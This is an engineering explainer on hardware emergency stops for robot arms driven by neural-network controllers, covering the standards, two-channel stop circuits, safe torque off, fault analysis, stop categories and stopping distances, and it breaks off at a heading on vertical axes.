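# Hardware emergency stops for machines run by learning controllers

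## What an emergency stop is and which rules govern it

An emergency stop is a safety function that brings a machine to a safe state when a person triggers it, usually by hitting a red button. For example, a neural network might control a robot arm that packs boxes in a warehouse, turning camera images into motor commands many times a second. If a worker leans in to free a jammed carton and the arm starts to swing toward the worker's head, a colleague can hit the button. The arm must then stop, whatever the network computes next.

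The network makes this harder to guarantee than in an older machine. Engineers who write a robot program line by line can, in principle, read it and work out which movements it can command. A controller whose behaviour comes from training, as a network's does, is a learning controller, even if it no longer learns in service. Engineers can test it in many situations but cannot list everything it might do in the next one. Designers therefore try to make the stop independent of the controller, building it from separate parts with their own reliability rating that act on the motor's power regardless of what the controller commands.

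This practice relies on the strong claim that engineers can build a stop that no software or model can override. The claim is plausible for a simple arm behind a fence, but less obvious for a robot that falls over when its motors lose power, a stop button that works by radio, or a motor drive whose safety circuits contain software.

### The vocabulary of stopping

The basic terms come from *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard on emergency stops, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and known as ISO 13850. It defines a safety function as one whose failure can immediately increase risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, has a similar definition, tied to the protective measure that the function serves. A rough test is to imagine the function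 failing without anyone noticing. On the packing arm, a failed box counter makes the stock figures wrong, but if the stop button fails, someone may get hurt, so only the stop is a safety function.

A safe state is the condition a machine must reach and hold after a stop. For the packing arm, that means standing still with its brakes on and its motors unable to move it. A safe state does not always require turning everything off. ISO notes that magnetic chucks (which hold steel parts magnetically) and brakes may have to keep working through an emergency stop, since a magnet that releases its load can drop it on the person the stop was meant to protect.

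An emergency stop differs from other stops in that a person starts it with a single action, to avert or reduce an emergency. A protective stop starts automatically when a safeguard detects a problem. Safeguards include devices such as a light curtain, which is a row of light beams across an opening, or a monitor that checks the arm's speed. A normal stop brings a machine to rest in ordinary use. The European Union requires every machine to have a control for it, and the power to the moving parts must be cut off once they have stopped. Where production needs the power to stay on, the Regulation allows an "operational stop", provided the machine monitors and maintains its standstill.

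People misuse emergency stops when a normal stop would do. Partly to discourage this, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, added a safety function for normal stopping. *The new standards for industrial robots*, a technical article from IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, gives the end of a shift as a typical use of this function, when the robot should stop without letting go of whatever it is holding.

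Emergency switching off cuts the electricity supply to all or part of an installation when the electricity itself is the danger, such as when someone is touching a live conductor. An emergency stop can halt a robot arm but leave terminals in its control cabinet live, so it does not protect an electrician working there from electric shock.

Stop categories describe how a machine stops, and in particular when its power goes off. In Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops*, a product manager at the automation firm Omron calls it a common misconception that "emergency stop" and "stop category" mean the same thing.

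### Why the emergency stop is only a backup

ISO classes the emergency stop as a "complementary protective measure" and forbids designers from using it in place of guards or other safety functions.

*How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes the death of Robert Williams at a Ford factory in Michigan in 1979. The automated inventory system had a problem, so Williams climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand. The arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle crushed him from behind and killed him instantly. Nobody found him for half an hour. A witness would have had to press an emergency stop, and nobody else was there.

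In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, climbed over a safety fence that would have cut the robot's power if he had unhooked it. He then accidentally set the arm moving, and it crushed him. Colleagues were nearby, but according to Posch they did not know the robot's controls, or that opening the fence would switch it off. A stop is of little use to people who cannot find or understand it. A plain red button addresses that problem, but not the time lost before someone presses it.

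An emergency stop comes late because somebody has to see the danger, decide to act, reach the button and press it, and the machine then needs time to come to rest. A fence protects people without anyone having to react or the machine having to stop. The Omron manager says in Control Design that an emergency stop does not prevent people from being exposed to the hazard. A learning controller probably makes the delay longer. Workers get used to an arm that repeats one programmed path and notice when it strays, but a wrong movement is harder to spot when the arm takes a slightly different path to each box.

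ISO warns maintenance staff that an emergency stop does not count as protection against unexpected start-up. Anyone working inside the machine should first isolate it from its energy sources and lock the isolator, because a passer-by could release the emergency stop button.

### What ISO 13850 requires

ISO requires that a single human action start the stop, and that hazardous movement then end without further intervention and without creating new hazards. Designers must also arrange the stop so that a person deciding whether to press it doesn't have to think about the consequences. This is fairly easy for a fenced packing arm, but it may be the hardest requirement in the standard to meet for a machine that holds a load in the air or balances on two legs.

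The emergency stop must also be available at all times and override all other functions and operations in every operating mode. The only limit is that it must not impair other protective functions, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. For the packing arm, this means that no network output can override the button, and that the button must also work during training and data collection.

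Once triggered, the stop latches, meaning the stop command stays in force until somebody resets it by hand. Until then, no start command may take effect on the stopped operations. This matters with a learning controller because the network may keep running while the arm stands still, and keep sending motor commands, which must have no effect. Unlatching the button resets the stop, which makes a restart possible but must not set the machine moving. The latch has its own product standard, IEC 60947-5-5, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), ISO's counterpart for electrical technology. The new edition, *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (2026), includes a review of the latch test.

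By default, each emergency stop button stops the whole machine. ISO allows a button to stop only part of the linked machinery where stopping all of it would create extra hazards or needlessly disturb production, but people must then be able to tell which button stops what. The standard does not cover hand-held machines, or machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

The trade magazine Control Design asked engineers and managers at suppliers a reader's question about whether an emergency stop button could be an icon on a screen. Those from Omron and EAO said an emergency stop needs a physical device, and the Omron manager added that the standards do not permit touchscreen buttons. A product marketing manager at Phoenix Contact thought a software version might be possible if the display, network and controller were all safety-rated, but knew of no display software that would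 allow it. These are suppliers' opinions, and EAO sells switches, but even the most permissive answer rules out an ordinary tablet.

### The map of standards

ISO 13850 specifies what an emergency stop must do. Other standards cover most of the engineering.

Machinery standards come in three types. Type-A standards give principles for all machines, type-B standards cover one safety aspect or one kind of safeguard, and type-C standards give detailed requirements for a particular kind of machine. ISO 13850 is type B, and ISO 10218, the robot standard, is type C. Where the two differ, ISO 10218 takes precedence.

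Three measures of reliability recur in them:

- Performance level (PL) is ISO 13849-1's grade, from a to e, for how reliably a safety function works, with e the highest.
- Safety integrity level (SIL) is the corresponding IEC grade, from 1 to 4 in IEC 61508 and from 1 to 3 in IEC 62061.
- PFH is the average frequency of dangerous failures of a safety function per hour.

IEC 60204-1 covers the electrical equipment of machines from the point where the supply connects. It contains the stop categories and the electrical requirements for emergency stops. The draft of its next edition, which BSI released for comment in Britain as *Safety of machinery*, leaves other standards to cover much of the guarding, interlocking and control that a machine needs.

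ISO 13849-1 gives designers a method for determining how reliable the stop circuit must be and for showing that it is. It applies to the safety-related parts of control systems, including hydraulic and pneumatic ones, and expresses reliability as a performance level (PL). IEC 62061 serves a similar purpose for machinery but uses safety integrity levels (SIL), and it was first written for electrical and programmable control systems. It is based on IEC 61508, the general standard for safety functions that depend on electrical, electronic or programmable systems in any industry. Makers of safety controllers and drives often certify their products to IEC 61508, so a machine builder may encounter it mainly on product data sheets. The second edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and IEC is preparing a third.

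ISO 10218:2025 applies these rules to industrial robots, with one part for the robot and one for the complete application or cell. The older edition required PL d for safety-related control functions in general, while the new one sets a default for each function. According to IBF Solutions, the default is PL c or SIL 1 for the emergency stop and PL d or SIL 2 for the protective stop. The protective stop, which is automatic, has to be more reliable, which fits the idea that the emergency stop button is a backup. Designers may depart from the defaults only after a more thorough risk assessment.

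The two standards that apply most directly to the emergency stop button, ISO 13850 and IEC 60204-1, don't have new editions yet. ISO's catalogue still lists the 2015 text of ISO 13850 as current, although a periodic review began in October 2025. The current text of IEC 60204-1 is IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2021), which combines the sixth edition of 2016 with an amendment. In February 2026, IEC approved the committee draft of a seventh edition for the next stage and scheduled a draft for vote for 30 November. Europe is only now adopting the 2021 amendment. The changes that IBF Solutions' *Die neue EN 60204-1:2018/A1:2025* lists as important concern earthing, electromagnetic compatibility and test references, not emergency stops.

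### The European legal requirement

Standards are voluntary in themselves, but in the European Union the duty to fit an emergency stop comes from law. From 20 January 2027 that law is the Machinery Regulation, which replaces Directive 2006/42/EC, where the clause is very similar. Some older summaries give 14 January. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that this date was a miscalculation in the published text, which a corrigendum corrected within days.

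The requirement is in Annex III, section 1.2.4.3. Manufacturers must fit one or more emergency stop devices that people can identify, see and reach quickly. The device must stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks and, where necessary, trigger safeguard movements, such as opening a press that has closed on a hand. It must latch, and releasing it must not restart the machine, only permit a restart. The function must be available at all times, whatever the operating mode. The European Union describes it in almost the same words as ISO, as a backup to other safeguards and not a substitute for them. The exceptions, which also match ISO's closely, cover portable hand-held or hand-guided machinery and machines where the device would not lessen the risk, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not allow the special measures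 the risk calls for.

Two other sections are relevant to whether software could override the stop. Under Section 1.2.5, the selected operating mode overrides every other mode except the emergency stop. Section 1.2.1, on control systems, requires that nothing prevent the machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command. Both sections specify a result and let the manufacturer choose how to achieve it. A builder who ran the button's signal through the same computer as the neural network would still have to show that no fault or error there could block the stop, which is very hard to do.

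Most manufacturers show that their machines meet the legal requirements by following harmonised standards, whose references the European Commission has published in the Official Journal. A machine that follows one of these standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. ISO 10218:2025 gained this status on 7 September 2026, but under the outgoing Directive. IBF Solutions expected the first list under the new Regulation to appear before the end of 2026 and to include most of the existing standards.

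The European Union has already amended the Regulation for machines that use AI. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, reports that the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will move into the Regulation by 2 August 2028. The amendment does not change the emergency-stop clause or the January 2027 date.

The Regulation does not apply to machinery specially designed and built for research, for temporary use in a laboratory. This exclusion is especially relevant to robots with learned policies, because many of them start out in laboratories. A university group that builds such a robot may have no duty under the Regulation to fit an emergency stop, although separate European rules on work equipment can still require the group's employer to provide one.

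## The circuit from the button to the motor

The packing arm's stop circuit runs from a red button to the point where electricity reaches the motors. *Approaching standard EN ISO 13849-1 by designing a basic safety function* (Baudoin and Bello, 2014) divides this kind of circuit into an input, a logic unit and an output. The input is the button. The logic unit, either a safety relay or a safety-rated computer, checks the button's signals and controls the output. The output removes the motors' power using either contactors (heavy-duty relays) or safe torque off (STO), a function inside the motor drive.

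### A button that breaks the circuit

An emergency stop button has normally closed contacts, meaning that they conduct while nobody is pressing it. A small current flows through them the whole time the arm runs and holds the motor's power switches closed. Pressing the button interrupts the current, so springs pull the switches open and the motor loses power. A cut cable, a loose terminal or a dead power supply also interrupts the current and stops the arm. Engineers call this the closed-circuit principle. If pressing the button instead sent a current to switch the motor off, a broken wire would go unnoticed until somebody needed the stop. The drawback of the closed-circuit design is that a bad connection sometimes stops the machine when nobody is in danger.

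The principle suits relays and contactors. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer et al., 2019), a handbook from the German accident insurers' safety institute, points out that nothing drives a relay to close when no current flows through its coil. A transistor is less predictable because an internal fault can make it conduct without a signal. A stop that relies on transistors therefore needs a circuit in which one such fault does no harm.

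Contacts can weld shut. Heavy currents wear the metal until it fuses. Hauke and colleagues add that very low currents combined with infrequent use can cause "cold welding", and an emergency stop button carries a low current and rarely moves. Its contacts are therefore direct-opening, meaning that rigid parts, with no spring in between, transmit the force of the hand and push the contacts apart even if they have welded. The latch then holds them open until somebody releases the button.

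In the simplest complete circuit, current runs through one button and the coil of one contactor. Hauke and colleagues rate an example of such a circuit at PL c, which is also the new default for a robot's emergency stop. But nothing in the circuit detects faults, and if the contactor's main contacts weld shut, pressing the button no longer stops the motor.

A builder might justify that for the emergency stop alone. But on many robots the protective stop, which has a default of PL d, switches off the motors through the same output. Texas Instruments' *Designing functional safety architectures for industrial robots* (2022), which draws on older editions of the standards, gives the usual rule for robots that no single fault in the safety-related parts may cause the loss of the safety function.

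### Two channels and a safety relay

Designers duplicate the circuit so that the emergency stop still works after a single fault. The button has two normally closed contacts, each with its own wires to the logic unit. Pressing the button opens both contacts, and opening either one is enough to stop the arm.

The logic unit is often a safety relay, a small module in the control cabinet. A typical one contains two internal relays whose output contacts are wired in series, so current passes only if both are closed. When either channel loses its current, the module opens its outputs. It also compares the channels, and if only one has opened, the other is faulty and the module will not restart.

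The internal relays have force-guided contacts, which the standards call mechanically linked. A rigid link joins the relay's contacts so that a normally open contact and a normally closed one can never both be closed. The normally open contact carries the output current, and the module uses the normally closed one to check it. If the output contact welds, the link keeps the checking contact open when the coil loses its current. The module tests for a welded contact in this way before each restart.

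Two channels give less protection if one accident can damage both. A forklift might crush the cable to the button and press the wires together. Hauke and colleagues list conditions under which a designer may rule out such a short circuit, for example if the wires are permanently fixed and protected by ducting, or run in separate cables. Those conditions are harder to meet for a handheld control unit on a trailing cable, so in that case the logic unit has to detect the short.

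The logic unit can detect contact between the two channels' wires by using test pulses, which are very brief interruptions in the current. It sends them down the two channels at different moments. If the wires touch, current from one channel fills the gap in the other. The unit detects that the gap is missing and switches off.

Test pulses can also check the unit's own outputs. Many safety-rated computers, and some safety relays, switch their outputs with transistors, which can fail in the conducting state. The unit turns each transistor off for an instant and checks that the voltage falls. The equipment at the other end must not stop in response to this pulse. *System examination drive electronics* (2012), from the safety-controls maker Pilz, recommends an input filter with a time delay. The filter delays a real stop by the same amount, so the delay should be only slightly longer than the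 pulse.

### Contactors and their feedback

The traditional output is a pair of contactors in series, placed either between the mains and the drive or between the drive and the motor. The safety relay supplies both coils. When it cuts that supply, both contactors open, although either one alone is enough to interrupt the power.

A contactor for safety use has a mirror contact, a small auxiliary contact that cannot close while any of the main contacts is closed. The installer wires the mirror contacts of both contactors into a feedback circuit on the safety relay. Before switching on, the relay checks that the feedback circuit is complete, which proves that both contactors opened after the last stop.

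If the first contactor has welded, pressing the button still stops the arm because the second contactor opens. The welded contactor's mirror contact stays open, so the feedback circuit is incomplete and the arm will not start again until somebody replaces the contactor.

Hauke and colleagues also describe an arrangement with only one contactor and a module that checks for welded main contacts. If the contactor fails to open, the module trips a circuit breaker further up the supply. The arm then runs slightly longer, because the breaker acts only after the contactor has failed, and the designer must allow for the extra time.

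### How safe torque off works inside a drive

Many modern drives can stop a motor from producing torque without a contactor. A drive converts alternating current from the mains into direct current on an internal supply called the DC bus. Six transistors, two for each of the motor's three connections, then switch this current on and off in a rapid pattern that makes the motor's magnetic field rotate. The rotating field exerts the torque that turns the rotor. NORD's *Brief overview safe stop* describes a drive in which a microcontroller generates the pattern and a driver circuit amplifies it for the transistors.

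STO blocks this pattern before it reaches the transistors, even if the microcontroller keeps generating pulses. KEB America explains that in its drives, the pulses pass through optocouplers, which carry a signal across an insulating gap as light. One STO input controls the power supply of the optocouplers for the upper three transistors, and a second input does the same for the lower three. Without that supply, the optocouplers cannot switch the transistors on. Current can flow through the motor only if an upper and a lower transistor conduct together, so removing either supply is enough to stop it.

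A transistor may still fail and conduct by itself. One such failure cannot turn the motor, because it does not complete a path for the current, but two in the wrong places can turn it a little. The manual section *Safe torque off function*, from the drive maker ABB, warns of this in motors with permanent magnets. A steady current through two failed transistors creates a stationary magnetic field, and the rotor turns to align with it and stops. Even with STO active, the shaft can turn by up to 180/p degrees, where p is the number of pairs of magnetic poles.

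With four pole pairs, that is 45 degrees at the motor. If the packing arm has a 100:1 gearbox, the joint moves by 0.45 degrees, or about 8 millimetres at the end of a one-metre arm. A joint without a gearbox could swing through the full 45 degrees, enough to hurt someone standing close.

The protection also depends on how the installer connects the drive. In the *Safe torque off function* section of another manual, ABB requires the use of both channels and says its safety figures do not apply otherwise. In SEW-Eurodrive's *STO safety concept*, a latching button acts on an external safety relay, which switches both poles of the drive's 24-volt STO signal, so a stray 24-volt connection on one wire cannot keep the motor enabled. Pilz notes that the STO terminals receive 24 volts permanently if nobody uses the function. If an installer adds a stop button but leaves that permanent supply in place,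 pressing the button has no effect.

Drives check their STO circuits too. SEW-Eurodrive's *Safety concept* describes a drive that blocks the pulses permanently if its internal diagnostics find a fault. Invertek Drives' *Safe torque off* describes a drive that trips if its two STO inputs switch more than 100 milliseconds apart, and someone then has to turn its power off and on again. These are manufacturers' accounts of their own products, but IFA, the German accident insurers' institute, describes the same principle from its experience of testing and certifying such equipment.

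### Why the motion controller cannot override the stop

Between the neural network and the drive sits a motion controller, ordinary electronics that turn the network's output into commands for the motors. It sends the drive an enable signal when the arm is to move. The motor can run only if

enable AND channel 1 AND channel 2

are all on. Pressing the stop button switches off both channels, and the result is then "off" whatever the enable signal does.

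With contactors, this AND is a set of switches in series, since current must pass through every one of them to reach the motor. With STO, the transistors need both the controller's pulses and the supply that carries them. The motion controller's program does not calculate the AND in either case, so a bug or an unexpected network output cannot change the result.

The motion controller can still stop the arm by itself by withdrawing the enable signal. IFA lists this as one way to remove torque, along with changing the commanded speed, blocking the pulses and opening a contactor on either side of the drive. It notes that the achievable performance level depends on how designers combine these methods. Withdrawing the enable signal and changing the commanded speed both rely on the drive's ordinary control electronics, so neither would be a good choice as the only means of stopping.

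The controller may read the state of the stop through a spare contact on the safety relay. Its software can then abandon the interrupted movement instead of trying to finish it when power returns. But the designer gives the controller no output that could close the safety contacts, energise the STO inputs or reset the safety relay.

Careless wiring can undo this separation. Where several units read the same signal, a faulty input can become an output and feed voltage back into the circuit. Hauke and colleagues mention that designers add diodes for this reason. If the motion controller read the button's own wires, such a fault might keep one channel on after somebody pressed the button. A separate signalling contact avoids the problem.

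Some accepted designs give an ordinary controller a part in the stop. In one PL d example from Hauke and colleagues, a standard programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial control computer, tells the drive to stop when somebody presses the button. A relay circuit independently switches off one of the drive's STO inputs after a short delay, so the motor still stops if the PLC fails. A builder could copy this design and replace the PLC with a learning controller, but the stop would then have only one channel that anyone could show to be reliable.

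### What happens when one part fails

The table below lists single faults in the packing arm's two-channel circuit, assuming that the safety relay uses test pulses. It covers both kinds of output.

| Fault | Immediate effect | What detects it | Does the next press stop the arm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken wire in one channel | The arm stops | The safety relay, because only one channel has opened | The arm has already stopped |
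| Short between the two channels | The arm stops | Test pulses | The arm has already stopped; even without test pulses, the button would still switch off at least one channel |
| Short across one of the button's contacts | None | The next press, when only one channel opens | Yes, through the other channel |
| One contactor welded | None while the arm is running | The mirror contact, after the next stop | Yes, the other contactor opens |
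| One internal relay stuck closed | None while the arm is running | Its force-guided checking contact, after the next stop | Yes, the other internal relay opens |
| One internal relay fails to close | The arm stops or will not start | The operator | The arm has already stopped |
| One STO channel stuck on | None | The drive's diagnostics, at the latest when the channels disagree | Yes, the other channel blocks the pulses |
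| Button stuck in the pressed position | The arm stays stopped | The operator | The arm has already stopped |
| Button jammed so that nobody can press it | None | Only an attempt to press it | No, someone must use another button |

A jammed button defeats both channels because both sets of contacts depend on the same moving part. According to Hauke and colleagues, the standards let designers disregard mechanical failure of an emergency stop button if they limit how often people operate it. The limit used to be 6,050 operations, or about sixteen and a half years at one press a day. This allowance is a judgement about a simple, well-made part, so it is little guide to a button that someone has hit with a pallet or clogged with resin. On a large machine, it helps to have several buttons within reach.

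The table covers only single faults. If both contactors weld, pressing the button will not stop the motor. The first fault therefore has to be detected and repaired before a second one occurs.

Connecting several buttons in series makes faults harder to detect. Suppose a short has bypassed one contact of button A. Pressing A opens only the other channel, so the arm stops and the safety relay blocks a restart. If someone then presses and releases button B, both channels open and close correctly. Some safety relays may then allow a restart, although the fault in A remains. Engineers call this fault masking. Hauke and colleagues warn of it for guard switches in series. In their example with three emergency stop buttons, they assume that people press only one at a time.

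### Reset and restart

Releasing the latched button must not restart the machine, so the circuit needs a separate start command. IDEC, which makes emergency stop buttons, describes a circuit in which both contactors stay open after the release until the operator presses a start button.

In a simple relay circuit, the start button closes a contactor, and one of the contactor's own contacts keeps its coil supplied after the operator lets go. Any interruption to that supply opens the contact, and the coil stays off until somebody presses start again. This also prevents the machine from starting by itself when power returns after a cut.

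A drive with STO may not provide this protection. Lenze warns in a drive manual that the drive restarts automatically when the STO request ends, and tells the machine builder to add external measures so that the drive restarts only after a confirmation. On the packing arm, if the network has kept running and the enable signal is still on, releasing the button meets the last condition for motion and the arm moves. A safety relay with manual reset prevents this by keeping the STO inputs off until someone confirms the restart. The builder can also require the motion controller to withdraw its enable signal and issue a new one.

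The reset button can fail as well. If holding it down were enough to reset the circuit, a jammed or taped-down button would make the reset automatic. Hauke and colleagues therefore want electronic units to reset the circuit only when the operator releases the button. In their light-barrier example, the start button is outside the danger zone, where the operator can see into it. A reset button for the packing arm should be in a similar place, because a person may still be next to the arm after an emergency.

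### Testing contacts that rarely move

Many of the checks in the table work only when something switches. An emergency stop button may go untouched for years, and a packing arm that runs day and night may keep its contactors closed for weeks, so a welded contact can go undetected that whole time.

For relays and contactors in two-channel circuits, Hauke and colleagues cite a minimum of one test a month at PL e and one a year at PL d. They also give the test intervals allowed by IEC 61800-5-2, the safety standard for electric drives, when a test would interrupt the machine's work and there is no reasonable technical alternative. These range from once a year at PL d to once a day for the most demanding PL e architecture.

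They prefer automatic tests, or at least automatic monitoring of the interval between tests, because in their experience people often neglect manual tests through laziness, work pressure or poor information. For example, a builder could have the safety relay open the contactors at the start of every shift and check the feedback before the arm moves.

Such a routine does not test the button, which has to be pressed to be tested. In one PL e example from Hauke and colleagues, the contactors switch at each start command, about twice a month, and the operating company has every emergency stop button pressed at least once a year. Testing the buttons one at a time, and investigating any failure to restart before pressing the next, keeps a working button from masking a faulty one.

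Electronic parts are easier to test often because a test pulse is too short to affect the motor. Processor and memory tests can also run in the background. For these, Hauke and colleagues suggest at least one test per shift in Category 3 circuits and one per hour in Category 4, the architecture category with the strictest fault-detection requirements.

### Choosing between relays, safety PLCs and STO

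A builder can use either a safety relay or a safety PLC to evaluate the button's signal, and either contactors or safe torque off (STO) to remove the motor's power. Any combination can work.

A hardwired safety relay does one fixed job, which nobody can change by loading a new program. A technician can follow its circuit on a drawing and check it with a meter. Relays suit a single arm with a few buttons. A warehouse with twenty arms and several stopping zones needs many more relays and wires, which makes a wiring mistake more likely.

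A safety PLC replaces much of that wiring with a program. In an example from Hauke and colleagues, the PLC has two processing channels, and if one fails, the other can still slow the motor and switch off its power. But if the programmer has made a mistake, both channels may carry out the same wrong instruction. Hauke and colleagues cite estimates of about 25 errors per 1,000 lines in ordinary software and two or three in well-written software. Safety programs are usually short, and builders can assemble them from certified function blocks, but they still have to test the combination.

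The computer that runs the neural network cannot replace a safety PLC. Hauke and colleagues consider a standard PC with a typical commercial operating system unsuitable for a safety-related control system. Texas Instruments describes designs that put safety channels inside a robot's main processors, but those are purpose-built and raise separate questions about sharing a chip with other software.

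Using STO at the output lowers system costs and shortens response times, according to Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, because the drive needs no external power contactors and can keep its supply voltage during the stop. STO also has no power contacts to wear out or weld. Contactors, however, let a builder add a safe stop to an older drive that has no STO function. With either method, the motor coasts unless something brakes it.

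STO does not make the equipment electrically safe. Schneider Electric's *Requirements for Using the Safety-Related Function STO* warns that the mains voltage and the DC bus voltage are still present in the drive, and calls for a separate switch to disconnect it. IFA considers neither electronic devices nor contactors suitable for isolating equipment to protect people from electric shock, although SEW-Eurodrive presents STO as a replacement for the "galvanic isolation" (a physical break in the electrical connection) that contactors provide. With either STO or contactors, an electrician therefore still needs the locked isolator, and must also let the DC bus discharge before working on the drive.

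## How a machine stops: stop categories and stopping distance

A moving machine takes time to stop after the power to its motors is cut. If the packing arm's motors lose power in mid-swing and nothing brakes it, the arm keeps moving until friction has used up its energy. The motors can also brake the arm before their power is cut, which usually stops it sooner but depends on more parts working. The stop categories of IEC 60204-1 describe these options.

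### Stop categories and drive functions

In a category 0 stop, the machine's motors lose power immediately. IFA describes this as an uncontrolled stop, because nothing controls how the machine comes to rest. In a category 1 stop, the motors keep their power while they brake the machine and lose it once the machine is still. In a category 2 stop, the motors brake the machine and keep their power afterwards.

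Modern drives have built-in functions for each stop category, which the drive standard IEC 61800-5-2 defines. The current text of the standard is IEC's *Adjustable speed electrical power drive systems* (2026), which combines the 2016 edition with an amendment. Pilz's *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2* matches the functions to the stop categories as follows.

| Stop category | Drive function | Power to the motor | Afterwards |
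|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe torque off (STO) | Off at once | No torque |
| 1 | Safe stop 1 (SS1) | On during braking, then off | No torque |
| 2 | Safe stop 2 (SS2) | On throughout | The motor holds its position |

SS2 ends in another function, the safe operating stop (SOS). The motor stays under position control and resists outside forces, while the drive checks that the shaft stays within a set distance of where it stopped. If the shaft moves further, the drive activates STO. IFA gives the example of a machine tool whose operator has to measure a workpiece partway through machining. If the motors lost power, the machine would lose its exact position.

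Safe brake control (SBC) is an output that switches an external mechanical brake. Designers combine it with STO or SS1 where gravity or another outside force could move the machine once the motor has no torque.

### Calculating the stopping distance

A simple formula shows how much the choice of category matters:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / 2a

Here v is the speed when somebody presses the button, t is the reaction time of the stop circuit and the drive, and a is the deceleration. The first term is the distance the machine covers before it starts to slow down, and the second is the distance it covers while slowing.

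Suppose the end of the packing arm is moving at 2 metres per second and the reaction time is 0.1 seconds. The arm travels 0.2 metres before it starts to slow. In a category 1 stop, the motors brake this arm at 10 m/s², so it travels another 0.2 metres, or 0.4 metres in all. In a category 0 stop, it coasts and friction slows it at 2 m/s², so it travels another metre, or 1.2 metres in all, three times as far.

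Speed matters even more, because the second term grows with the square of the speed. At 1 metre per second, the arm stops in 0.15 metres with braking and 0.35 metres without. It therefore travels less far coasting from 1 metre per second than braking from 2.

The formula assumes that the speed stays constant during the reaction time, which is not safe to assume with a learning controller because the network's commands still reach the motors until the stop takes effect. If the network is accelerating the arm at 10 m/s², the arm reaches 3 m/s in that tenth of a second, and its total stopping distance with braking is 0.7 metres instead of 0.4. A careful designer would use the highest speed the arm could reach by the end of the reaction time.

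### Why an emergency stop must end with the power off

An emergency stop may use only category 0 or category 1, probably because a category 2 stop relies on working electronics to keep the machine still. After a category 2 stop, the packing arm's drives hold it in place, so a faulty drive or a stray command could move it. SOS would detect the movement and cut the torque, but only after the arm had moved a little, which could injure someone whose hand is trapped or who is leaning in to free a colleague. After a category 0 or 1 stop, the motors have no torque, whatever the controller commands. The rule is harder to apply to a walking robot, which may fall over without power.

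The designer chooses between categories 0 and 1 through a risk assessment. *Stop and Emergency Stop Function* (2013), by the drive maker Kollmorgen, describes the options as switching off the power as fast as possible, provided this causes no further hazard, or controlling the machine so that the dangerous movement ends as fast as possible. IFA regards the run-down time, from the stop command until the drive is still, as decisive. Some machines, such as presses, have a limit on this time.

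By that measure, category 1 suits the packing arm at full speed. Category 0 makes more sense for a machine that is slow or has so much friction that it stops almost at once. Category 0 also has fewer ways to fail, since it does not rely on the drive to brake the machine.

### Who commands the braking

SS1 has two common forms. In SS1-t ("t" for time), braking starts and the drive activates STO after a fixed delay. In SS1-r ("r" for ramp), the drive checks the actual speed against the planned fall in speed and activates STO early if the two do not match. The standard also allows a third form, SS1-d, in which the safety function itself controls the deceleration, but IFA knew of no product that used it.

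In SS1-t, an ordinary controller often commands the braking. Schneider Electric's *SS1* describes a standard, non-safety controller that also receives the stop request and starts the deceleration, and a safety module that activates STO when the set time runs out. Builders can arrange the same sequence with separate parts, as in the earlier example of a PLC backed by a delayed relay. In SEW-Eurodrive's *SS1-t (safe stop 1 with time control according to EN 61800-5-2)*, the controller brakes the drive by sending it progressively lower speed commands before the relay switches off the STO input.

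An ordinary controller is therefore involved in the stop again, but only in the first half. It affects how far the machine travels but cannot prevent the loss of power at the end, because the timer is safety-rated and runs regardless of what the controller does. The stopping distance depends on the controller even when the drive is certified, because the 2016 edition of IEC's drive standard does not cover whether the commands a drive receives are valid. The drive's safety rating therefore does not show that the controller will command the right ramp.

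The builder of the packing arm should therefore design it so that pressing the button immediately stops the network from controlling the motion. A signalling contact on the safety relay can switch the motion controller to a short, fixed program that slows every joint, and the controller can ignore the network's output until after the restart. The network is a poor choice for stopping the arm because people press the button when the arm does something unexpected, which is when the network is least likely to behave as it did in testing.

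### When the braking fails

With SS1-t, nothing monitors the braking during the delay. IFA warns that the motor could fail to slow down and, in the worst case, accelerate. The table below applies this to the packing arm, starting from 2 metres per second with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds. It assumes an SS1-t delay of 0.3 seconds after the reaction time, an arm that cannot exceed 3 metres per second, and an SS1-r drive that cuts the torque after 0.05 seconds of failed braking.

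| What happens after the button is pressed | Stopping distance |
|---|---|
| SS1, and the arm brakes correctly | 0.4 m |
| STO, and the arm coasts | 1.2 m |
| SS1-r, but the arm keeps its speed until the drive cuts the torque | 1.3 m |
| SS1-t, but the arm keeps its speed until the delay ends | 1.8 m |
| SS1-t, but the arm accelerates at 10 m/s² to its top speed | 3.3 m |

If braking fails under SS1-r, the arm travels only 0.1 metres farther than it would in a category 0 stop. Under SS1-t, the extra distance depends on the delay, and at 2 metres per second each additional tenth of a second adds 0.2 metres. The delay cannot be very short, because the arm needs 0.2 seconds to brake. Lenze's *i700 BS*, an application example for a drive, calls for a delay longer than the motor's stopping time, with an allowance for the timer's tolerances.

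IFA concludes that SS1-t is unsuitable where an unbraked or accelerating motor is unacceptable under the risk assessment. Its example is a sugar centrifuge with a drum that weighs tons. An unbalanced drum has to stop quickly, before it breaks loose, and a faulty drive that accelerated it could be disastrous. IFA considers SS1-r essential for this machine.

But SS1-r only detects that the braking has failed and then cuts the torque, so the machine coasts. According to IFA, the power electronics of all known drives of this kind have a single channel, so one fault can weaken or stop the braking. A power cut can also stop the braking, although some drives run their control electronics from energy stored on the DC bus and can still brake the motor to a stop.

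Coasting is unacceptable for some machines. IFA mentions calender rolls, which press material between heavy rotating cylinders and can draw in a worker's hand. If people work close to the rolls, the braking must still work after a fault, and the designer may need to add a mechanical brake. The packing arm's 1.2 metres of coasting might be tolerable behind a fence, but without one the arm probably needs a second means of braking.

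### Vertical axes and spring-applied brakes

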